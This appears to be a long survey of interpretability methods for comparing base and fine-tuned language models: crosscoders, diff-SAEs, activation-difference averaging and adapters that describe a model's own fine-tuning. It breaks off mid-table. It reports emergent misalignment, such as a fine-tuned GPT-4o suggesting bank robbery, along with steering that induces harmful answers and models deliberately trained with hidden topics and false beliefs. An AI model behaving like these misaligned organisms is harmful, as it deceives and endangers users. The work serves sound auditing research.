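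Patching the template tokens works because later layers can read from earlier positions. These tokens come before the reply, so anything the chat model stores there, such as whether the request is harmful, is available for the whole reply. The comparison excludes the first reply token because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, where the patch supplies the exact chat activation. The divergence there would be close to zero whatever happened elsewhere. Patching the template tokens still leaves part of the gap open, so chat-tuning also changes how the model processes ordinary words.

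The choice of format therefore affects what a crosscoder can find. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns in plain text because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. They found 265 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues, who later analysed the same crosscoder, think the missing template and a dictionary less than a quarter the size of their own may both have contributed to the low number. Measuring drift on chat transcripts without the chat template could miss much of what chat-tuning changed.

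### Training on the difference itself

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity to describe what the two models share. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up post by the same team, tried a BatchTopK dictionary trained directly on δ, called a diff-SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, the diff-SAE closed 88% of the divergence gap and its errors closed 30%, while the crosscoder and its errors each closed about 60%.

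The crosscoder's loss explains part of its disadvantage. The squared length of the missed change is

‖e′ − e‖² = ‖e′‖² + ‖e‖² − 2 e · e′,

but training the crosscoder reduces only the first two terms. Suppose both errors have length 1. If they are identical, the crosscoder captures the change between the models perfectly. If they point in opposite directions, the missed part has a squared length of 4, although the reconstruction loss is the same. A diff-SAE minimises the missed part directly, so we would expect it to do better on a test that patches in the change.

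The diff-SAE's advantage also held when the researchers used only latents with low latent-scaling ratios. With cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.6, the diff-SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder closed 10% to 20%. The diff-SAE had many more latents below those cutoffs, so the researchers also trained a small diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents. It still closed 37% and 55% of the gap with the latents below the two cutoffs, and 82% with all its latents.

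They also trained an ordinary dictionary on the chat model and used latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents. Like the diff-SAE, this method found many more of these latents than the crosscoder did, and they were easy to interpret, but they were no better than the crosscoder's at closing the gap. A third attempt applied latent scaling to a dictionary for the base model, but nobody could interpret the resulting latents.

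The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in δ, and the chat dictionary explained 91% of the variance in the chat model's activations. The post suggests that the diff-SAE ignores parts of δ that have no effect on behaviour. That could be true, but the two percentages are shares of different quantities and aren't enough to establish that the unexplained 18% has no effect. The errors recover 30%, which suggests that some of the unexplained variance does affect behaviour.

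Training on δ makes interpretation harder because any concept that both models represent equally strongly cancels in the subtraction. A diff-SAE latent can show that something about refusals changed, but not what else the models were representing at the time. A crosscoder shows both the change and the shared concepts in one dictionary.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single topic makes the crosscoder's preference for shared latents more of a problem, because the change is small and adds little to the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. It combines a crosscoder with the idea behind the diff-SAE by adding a third term to the loss,

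‖δ − Σ zⱼ (d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖².

The sum excludes a shared group of latents that makes up 20% of the dictionary. The shared latents are given more active slots to represent what the models have in common, but only the other 80% of latents are used to predict δ.

The training text also differs. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran each prompt with its reply through both models. Replies from the fine-tuned model are more likely to show the altered behaviour, so δ should contain more of it. These prompts and replies made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default the mixture also included the data used to fine-tune the model, but they report that leaving it out didn't qualitatively change the results.

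For each of the ten models, they took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model and tested them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. They found at least one relevant latent in all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared latents did so in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one version).

One model had learned the false belief that professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F. Steering the base model with the latent made it endorse the claim, which it otherwise rejected. In models fine-tuned on bad advice, steering with one latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers, and another latent controlled refusals. Positive steering with the first latent induced harmful answers in the base model more reliably than negative steering removed them from the fine-tuned model.

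The weakest case was a model that had learned to like cats from training on number sequences. Steering had inconsistent effects on general prompts. It made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Under negative steering, the fine-tuned model stopped naming cats when asked for its favourite animal. The latent also fired on number sequences similar to those in the training data, so it seems connected to the fine-tuning, though it isn't a clean "likes cats" direction.

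Kassem and colleagues judged success knowing what each model had learned, which makes the count of ten out of ten less reliable. They also ran a blind comparison, in which a language model received a latent's top five examples and two steered replies and had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Their method did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary, on false facts and harmful advice, and both got full marks on the secret word. The lens did better on the cat preference. However, its scores were the best results from its original paper, where an agent could also question the model, so the test conditions differed.

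To check for false discoveries, Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One model's share of each latent's total length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent appeared specific to either copy. This test is easy to pass because δ is zero on every token. A harder test would compare two fine-tunes on the same data with different random seeds, or a fine-tune on harmless text with its base model. In both cases δ would not be zero, but there would be no peculiar behaviour to find.

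### Comparing models with different architectures

Methods based on δ do not work for separately trained models, whose coordinates don't correspond. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns separate directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies a crosscoder to another such pair, a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

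Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A latent reserved for Llama has no direction in Qwen, so it plays no part in reconstructing Qwen's activations, and training never pushes it to become shared. They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to only one model.

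The dictionary for the real models had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese government's positions. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square, but steering this latent one way produced propaganda, and steering it the other way produced a more truthful reply. A Llama latent made the model assert American superiority. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences of this kind. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a latent they hadn't known about, which made GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests on copyright grounds. With strong steering, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Negative steering stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it had been asked to reproduce.

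To check that a latent is exclusive without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. The political and copyright latents all received the highest exclusivity score. However, a latent can also score high because the map translated its direction badly. The map minimises average error, so it may translate rare directions badly even if the other model has a good equivalent. They claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart for the direction, and note that it may still have the concept.

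Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the paper recommends using the method to screen for candidates. The results also varied across three random seeds. The general latent for Chinese government positions appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice, as did the latents for narrower topics such as Taiwan. Preliminary attempts on a base model and its own fine-tuned version ran into difficulties. The design may be a poor fit there because the two models share nearly everything, and if a concept ends up with one reserved latent in each model, training cannot merge them.

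## Does fine-tuning create new features or reuse old ones?

A latent that only the fine-tuned model uses may be a feature that fine-tuning created, or an old feature that now responds to different text. Researchers disagree about which is more common, partly because "new" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "new"

Suppose each activation has three coordinates. The base model uses the first for danger and the second for politeness, and always leaves the third at zero. After fine-tuning, the model answers "Sorry" when asked for help picking a lock. It could have learned this in three ways.

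- *A new direction.* The lock request now sets the third coordinate to 1, and later layers turn this into "Sorry".
- *A new trigger for an old direction.* The base model already set the danger coordinate to 1 for requests about explosives, and answered "Sorry". Now the lock request sets it to 1 as well.
- *A new effect of an old direction.* The lock request sets the danger coordinate to 1 in both models. The base model's later layers only added a warning, but the fine-tuned model's later layers produce "Sorry".

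On the lock request, the activation difference δ is (0, 0, 1) for the new direction, (1, 0, 0) for the new trigger, and zero for the new effect. A dictionary with one latent for danger and one for politeness would miss the new direction, fully capture the new trigger, and show no change for the new effect.

The answer can also depend on the layer. If fine-tuning gives an old direction at layer 10 a new effect, the activations at some later layer must differ from the base model's, possibly along a direction that the base model never used there.

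New knowledge doesn't require a new direction either. When Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned which country the invented place "Loc_fcfb46ee" belongs to, it could have stored the fact by making the name activate an existing direction for that country.

These distinctions are less clear in real models. Base activations vary at least slightly along almost every direction, so whether the base model "uses" a direction is a matter of degree. It is also unclear whether a fixed combination of old directions counts as new. Galichin and colleagues would call it reuse, since they conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones. But one could reasonably call the combination new if the base model never formed it.

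### The argument for reuse

The argument has three premises.

1. Dictionaries trained on the base model also fit the fine-tuned model's activations.
2. Researchers can find directions in the base model that control the new behaviour.
3. Strengthening one of those directions reproduces the behaviour.

If all three are true, the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning made more use of something the model already had.

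The first premise is weak because an old dictionary can fit well and still miss much of δ, as an earlier section showed. Arguments from cosine similarity have the same weakness. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model prompted to show a personality with a version fine-tuned to have it. On a personality questionnaire, the cosine between their activations was above 0.90 at every layer, and the paper suggests that pretrained models already represent personality traits. But activations with a cosine of 0.90 can still differ substantially. Two models reading the same questionnaire may also have similar activations whatever their personalities. Comparing a model prompted to be outgoing with one fine-tuned to be shy would show how much of the similarity comes from the trait.

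The second premise is too easy to satisfy. A common way to extract a direction is to average the activations over texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. This always gives a vector unless the two averages are identical, so finding one is little evidence of what the model represents. Failing to extract a direction is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can miss a direction for a character trait that is recoverable by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model. No result could refute the premise if a successful extraction counts as evidence that a direction is old but a failed one never counts as evidence that it is new.

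The third premise depends on which model is steered. A direction from the base model may cause the behaviour only in the fine-tuned model, whose later layers have changed. The next three experiments differ on this point.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studies how training on a narrow kind of bad answer can make a model malicious in general. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each set containing insecure code or wrong advice in one field. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

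They applied the dictionary from GPT-4o's pretrained version to the model before and after this training, and narrowed down its latents in three steps.

1. They averaged each latent's activation over 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most, on average over nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the 40 that made it most misaligned.
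3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the largest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then selected the ten latents with the strongest effects.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it fires most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering against it suppressed malicious answers in the misaligned models.

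The harmful fine-tuning seems to have reused an existing direction. The direction already had a recognisable use in the pretrained model and already caused malicious answers in GPT-4o before this fine-tuning. Afterwards, it also became active on ordinary questions.

A further experiment suggests why training would activate the toxic persona latent. The researchers steered GPT-4o with the latent, without changing the model's weights, and measured its loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening this latent is therefore a quick way to reduce the training loss on wrong advice, even though it also affects answers on other subjects.

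The experiment is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning added nothing new. The dictionary came from the pretrained model, so the search could not have found a new direction. The steering effect in the original GPT-4o is also partly due to selection, because the researchers chose latents that produced it. Suppression in the misaligned models is better evidence because the researchers did not select for it, but steering strongly away from toxic language might suppress malicious answers whatever caused them.

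No single latent reproduced the full pattern of behaviour of any fine-tuned model either. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. A mixture of old directions could explain this, with or without a new one. One could test this by returning all ten latents to their original activations in a misaligned model and measuring how much misalignment remains.

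### Persona vectors from early pretraining

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions for character traits such as a tendency to flatter the user. To compute one, they prompt a chat model to show a trait and then its opposite. A second model discards replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the average activation over the remaining replies with the trait, minus the average over those with its opposite. Researchers use such vectors to steer models, monitor fine-tuning and filter training data.

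Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted these vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The traits were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. To steer, the researchers added

c · μ · v / ‖v‖

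to the residual stream, where v is the persona vector, μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer, and c is a fixed fraction. This keeps the strength comparable between checkpoints whose activations differ in length.

Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from pretraining checkpoints still steered the final chat model. The researchers used random and shuffled vectors as controls, and found qualitatively similar results in another model, Apertus-8B. They conclude that post-training reuses these directions instead of creating them.

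This avoids a weakness of the GPT-4o study, because nobody chose the vectors for their effect on the fine-tuned model. It also shows that the chat model's later layers still respond to directions from long before chat-tuning. But the pretrained model could already write evil or impolite characters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a behaviour the model lacked would need a new direction.

The claim that the same direction persists is also stronger than the measurements support. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so they shared about 9% of their squared length. That is far more than random vectors would share, but two quite different vectors can have similar effects when the steering is strong. Removing the shared part from an early vector and steering with the rest would show whether the shared part was responsible for the early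 vector's effect.

The old vectors' directions persisted after fine-tuning, but they had less effect on the model's replies. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impolite vector, while the evil and sycophantic vectors became less effective only after preference training with DPO.

### A backtracking direction that works in only one model

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They had the reasoning model answer 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the sentences in which it backtracked.

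They then ran the same written solutions through both models and recorded activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over all sentences from the average before backtracking. The resulting vectors from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

| Steering vector from | Steering the base model | Steering the reasoning model |
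|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The two vectors worked about equally well in the reasoning model. Neither worked in the base model, so the failure there can't be explained by the base model's vector being a poor copy. The base model has a direction that the reasoning model uses for backtracking, but the base model's later layers don't turn it into backtracking. This is consistent with fine-tuning giving an existing direction a new effect, and it contradicts the third premise as usually stated.

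The direction doesn't work simply by making the word "Wait" more probable. Ward and colleagues multiplied the base model's vector by the output weights to see which words it directly promotes, and found no substantial boost for "wait" or "but". Several other interventions, including vectors for other reasoning steps, had much smaller effects. Random noise also increased backtracking somewhat, so part of the response may be a general reaction to disturbance.

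The direction's exact meaning is unclear. It is active on many tokens unrelated to backtracking, and sometimes inactive when the model backtracks. The base model was processing solutions written by the reasoning model, so the direction could represent anything that tends to come before "Wait", such as uncertainty or the start of a new step. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together cause backtracking.

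The measure of backtracking is also rough, because it counts how often the model writes "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences flagged by a similar keyword rule were backtracking when the model was not steered, but only 48% at high steering strengths. Some of the increase may therefore come from the model writing these words more often without changing its approach. However, when the researchers read flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be correctly flagged.

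A cosine of 0.74 means that the two vectors share about 55% of their squared length. The reasoning model's vector could contain something new in the remaining 45%, and steering with only that part would help test this. The layers above layer 10 could also use new directions to turn the old signal into a decision to backtrack, but this experiment did not look for new directions there.

### Earlier evidence from circuits and small models

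The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses old mechanisms predates these experiments. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks objects. The model receives a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and must predict what is in one of seven boxes.

They looked for the *circuit*, the parts of the model that together perform the task, and found 72 attention heads. Each attention module contains several heads, which move information between tokens separately. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output. They then repeated the test with the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

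| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Not fine-tuned | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original model's circuit recovered 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism.

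Those percentages make the old circuit look more important for the improvement than it was. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, from 66% to 82%, but the 72 heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of those points. The rest required other heads. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly including the original 72. The added heads appeared to do the same jobs as the old ones, so the mechanism may well be the same, with more heads carrying it out.

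They also copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned level, but those outputs already contain the answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position is a more informative test, because Llama-7B's own heads still have to use that position to find the object. This also raised accuracy substantially, which shows that the base model could use the position information from the fine-tuned models.

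Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small models whose abilities they could control. In one task, they pretrained a model to count a letter in a string, almost always *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every training example right by counting *a* and adding one. A model that did this would answer "four" instead of "seven" for a string with three *a*s and seven *b*s.

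After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count occurrences of *a*. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a *wrapper* around the old ability. They found something similar when they fine-tuned children's-story models to avoid plot twists. One of these models wrote a twist in 12% of its stories, which rose to 56% after 30 steps of training to write twists again. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

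The quick recovery shows that the old ability survived, but fine-tuning may also have added something new, because a model can keep an old feature and gain another. In the same experiments, the model did learn to count *b* when it was trained with a higher learning rate and on data in which the shortcut sometimes failed. The control model was also writing twists in 81% of its stories after 3,000 steps, so fine-tuning eventually taught it an ability that it had seen no examples of in pretraining.

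*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* cites the entity-tracking study as consistent with its own findings. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* lists both earlier studies among those that favour reuse, but says that conclusive evidence "remains elusive". It argues that much of this research examined a single circuit or used toy models, so the methods may not extend to the fine-tuning of large models.

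### The case for new directions

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents from the previous section are the best candidates for new directions, and almost all of them passed the check for false labels.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows theoretically that fine-tuning can create a feature. It considers a small network whose target task needs one feature that the network did not learn in pretraining. Under the paper's assumptions, fine-tuning learns a neuron for the missing feature and leaves the old features intact. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension, d. When the network learns the same task from scratch, that number also grows with the number of features. Old features therefore reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new one, so a short fine-tune on little data is not by itself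 evidence of reuse.

This result doesn't show how often language models learn new directions, because the network has only two layers and the setup ensures that its old features aren't enough for the task. A large language model is trained on so much text that some mixture of its old features may be good enough for most fine-tuning tasks. Training could then lower the loss by adjusting that mixture, as with the toxic persona, before a new feature had time to develop.

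### Why a crosscoder can't settle it

Because a crosscoder's latent has the same activation in both models, it can't represent one feature that fires on different text in each.

Suppose both models use the same danger direction for explosives, but only the fine-tuned model also uses it for lock requests. An ideal crosscoder would have a shared latent for explosives and a chat-only latent for lock requests, and both latents would have the same direction in the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder would also have a chat-only latent for lock requests if fine-tuning had created a new direction for them, so we can't tell from the chat-only label alone whether fine-tuning reused a direction or created one.

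Latent scaling doesn't separate these cases either, because it measures the base model only on tokens where the latent fires. On lock requests, the base model has no activation along the direction, whether the direction is new or an old one with a new trigger. The crosscoder's training also doesn't account for how later layers use an activation, so the crosscoder can't detect a new effect unless the change appears in the activations of the layer it was trained on.

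Comparing the chat-only latent's direction with those of the shared latents would help show whether fine-tuning reused an old feature. A close match would be good evidence that it did. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the feature is new, because the crosscoder may not have learned the old feature or may have split it among several latents.

### A test that could distinguish the three meanings

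The test should start from a direction v that controls the behaviour in the fine-tuned model and is derived from that model's activations, for instance by taking a difference of averages or training a dictionary on δ. The researcher would then make four measurements, all at the same layer.

| Measurement | New direction | New trigger | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the base model use v on ordinary text? | No more than control directions | Yes | Yes |
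| Is v active in the base model on the prompts that cause the behaviour? | No | No | Yes |
| Does adding v to the base model's activations cause the behaviour? | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Do the fine-tuned model's later layers produce the behaviour from the base model's activations? | No | No | Yes |

The first measurement needs the most care because some variation along v is almost guaranteed. Better evidence that the base model uses v would be that the texts with the highest activation along v share a recognisable subject, and that removing v on those texts changes the model's predictions more than removing a control direction with the same variance.

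Ward and colleagues have already found the "no" in the third row for the backtracking direction. Running the reasoning model's layers above layer 10 on the base model's activations would fill in the fourth row. If this hybrid model backtracked normally, fine-tuning would mainly have changed how the later layers use the base model's activations. If it didn't, fine-tuning must also have changed something important in the earlier layers.

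Testing a single direction can show only that reuse or novelty occurs. To estimate which is more common, a researcher would have to test enough directions to account for most of the change in behaviour, and report how much of that change comes from reused directions and how much from new ones. Many cases will probably be mixed, with an old direction that both activates on new inputs and has a stronger effect.

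The test also needs cases with a known answer. Jain and colleagues' story models would be suitable, because some were pretrained on stories with plot twists and others were not. If both kinds were then fine-tuned to write twists, the test should show more reuse in the models that had twists in their pretraining data. If it showed equal reuse in both, it would be too insensitive to detect a new direction in a larger model.

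## What can be learned about the change without a dictionary?

Averaging the activation difference δ over many texts takes much less work than training and interpreting a dictionary. If a model was fine-tuned on a single topic, this average is often enough to identify the topic.

### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a four-step method called the Activation Difference Lens. It needs the weights of both models but not the fine-tuning data.

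1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
2. Average δ over the samples, separately for each position. This gives five vectors, each written δ̄ here.
3. Translate each vector into tokens with two existing tools, the Logit Lens and Patchscope.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, using the largest strength that keeps its answers coherent.

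The Logit Lens treats δ̄ as if it came from the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to δ̄ and lists the most probable tokens. This skips the upper half of the model, which would normally process δ̄ further.

Patchscope, unlike the Logit Lens, passes δ̄ through the model's later layers. The researcher writes a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat" and "blue → blue", and ends with a question mark. They then replace the middle-layer activation at the last token with a multiple of δ̄. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. Patchscope gave better results than the Logit Lens.

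For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. Steering also brought out the topic of the fine-tuning. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

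The change at one token can be written as δ = u + r, where u is the same for every text and r varies with the text's content and averages zero. Averaging over n independent texts mostly cancels r, leaving u plus a remainder about 1/√n times as long as a typical r. With 10,000 texts, the remainder is about 1% as long as a typical r, so u is easy to detect even if it is only a tenth as long as r. The lens therefore detects exactly the part of the drift that centred measures subtract.

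In some models, the first position of every text holds the same start marker. Later tokens can't influence this marker, so its δ is identical in all 10,000 samples, whether or not fine-tuning shifts other tokens in the same way. The later positions are better evidence of a general offset. Minder and colleagues looked at up to 128 positions and found that later ones generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, but still some.

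### Can an agent identify the fine-tuning?

Minder and colleagues applied the lens to 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, six had learned to give clues to a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

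An agent based on GPT-5 had to describe the fine-tuning using the token lists, the steered and normal answers, and a few prompts it could send to both models. Other agents received only normal answers but could send up to 50 prompts. A grading model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually required identifying the general topic, while 4 or 5 required specific details, such as the false oven temperature.

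| Agent | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens more than doubled the success rate for the broad objective and raised the rate for details about thirtyfold, from 1% to 30%. The second ratio is very uncertain. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% probably counts individual runs. With five runs per model, that would be one or two successes out of 165. One or two more successes without the lens would have halved the ratio, though the gap would still be large.

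Agents without the lens did very well on the secret-word models, whose responses openly described playing a guessing game. The lens helped most with models whose responses did not reveal, unprompted, what they had learned.

The researchers also tried a harder comparison, between a chat model trained on false facts and the original pretrained model. Here δ includes the effects of chat-tuning as well. The agent's scores did not differ significantly from those in the easier comparison, so the narrow fine-tuning still dominated the average.

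### Why is there a constant offset?

Minder and colleagues think the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. Nothing in the data penalises it for doing so on other subjects.

They tested this by removing the change along the offset's direction. If u is now δ̄ scaled to length 1, they replaced the fine-tuned activation h′ with

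h′ − (δ · u) u,

which restores the base model's value along u and leaves every other direction alone. On the false-fact documents, the loss rose in all three models tested, so the change along u had been helping. On ordinary text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the same change had been hurting them there. For Gemma 3 1B the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but about as much as with control directions.

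The controls were differences between the base model's activations at random pairs of tokens, which are a stricter baseline than random vectors. The controls' average effect was close to zero in the other two models.

This is good evidence that the direction matters, but not that the *constant* part of the change does. The formula removes each token's own change along u, which may be large on some tokens and small on others. Subtracting the same vector δ̄ from every token would test the constant part by itself.

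#### Mixing in other text

If uniform training data cause the offset, adding unrelated text should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a score above 2. With 80,000 samples, answers steered with δ̄ were hardly any closer to the training data than unsteered answers, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

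It is surprising that 4,000 samples were enough, because ten of every eleven training texts still concerned the false facts. A model that could not distinguish the two kinds of text would predict best if it kept favoring text about those facts. Perhaps a few unrelated texts are enough to teach the model to use a text's opening words to determine whether it concerns the false facts. Measuring δ̄ separately at the first and fifth tokens as the mixture changes would help test this, because the model has almost no context at the first token.

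Mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. The effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces disappeared with the first 4,000 samples. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened the belief. Some of the drop in readability may therefore have come from the model learning the behaviour less well, rather than learning it in a less obvious form.

### Are these models good stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning?

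Safety researchers often test their methods on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behaviour. Researchers can score a method because they know the right answer, but the offset makes the test too easy. Minder and colleagues found few or no detectable traces after ordinary chat-tuning, and weaker but partly detectable traces in vision-language models adapted to a particular field.

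The lack of traces doesn't mean that chat-tuning changes a model less. The patching experiments with crosscoders found large effects of chat-tuning at template tokens and early in replies. Changes that depend on the request largely cancel in an average over web text, and the lens can't show changes at template tokens if the text contains none.

Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a normal release. This applies to several results from earlier sections. Kassem and colleagues, for example, found a relevant latent in all ten of their models, but those included the same kinds of false-fact, secret-word and cat-loving models. A dictionary that recovers the behaviour in such a model may only have learned the offset, which can be found by averaging with much less computation. A fair test of a new method would compare its results with those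 of the lens on the same models.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with weaker learning by comparing models that show a behaviour about equally often. They trained 61 versions of two models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in any military context. For a given model and behaviour, most versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the reference version's rate.

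Six of the training methods were supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on documents that describe the behaviour, and DPO, each with and without unrelated data. A seventh worked the behaviour into the data for OLMo 2's original DPO stage, so the model learned it along with everything else, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

Szablewski and colleagues then tried four ways of reading the models, including steering with average activation differences and the Logit Lens. The results varied greatly between training methods, and their ranking changed with the behaviour, the model and the reading technique. The most consistent pattern was that the integrated models were often harder to read than the others. So models can behave the same even when the change is more visible in one than in another, and differences in how well they learned can't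 explain all the variation.

The researchers also trained 96 models on conversations generated by the first set or by prompted models, always using a teacher from the other model family. These models were generally much harder to interpret than the first set. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. All the models were small and the behaviours harmless, so more serious changes to larger models could leave clearer traces.

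Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the behaviour allows, which is a sensible minimum. Testing each method on several versions of the same behaviour, including an integrated one, would be better, because the way a single version was trained could make a method look excellent or useless.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their own fine-tuning. The method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts by making thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known label. The researchers then train a single LoRA adapter that works with all of them. If Mᵢ is a fine-tuned model, q a question and yᵢ the correct answer, training minimises the average of

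−log P(yᵢ | q), computed by Mᵢ with the adapter added.

The researchers ask every model the same question, such as "What topic were you trained on?". The adapter's weights are also the same each time, so it can produce the right answer only by using something in Mᵢ. After training the adapter, the researchers add it to a fine-tuned model it has never been combined with.

In the main experiment, each model was meant to mention a particular topic only after a code phrase with three particular digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others. In a second experiment, each model was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply the headline. This experiment used 8,760 models for training and 100 for testing. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

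| Adapter | Hidden topic, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
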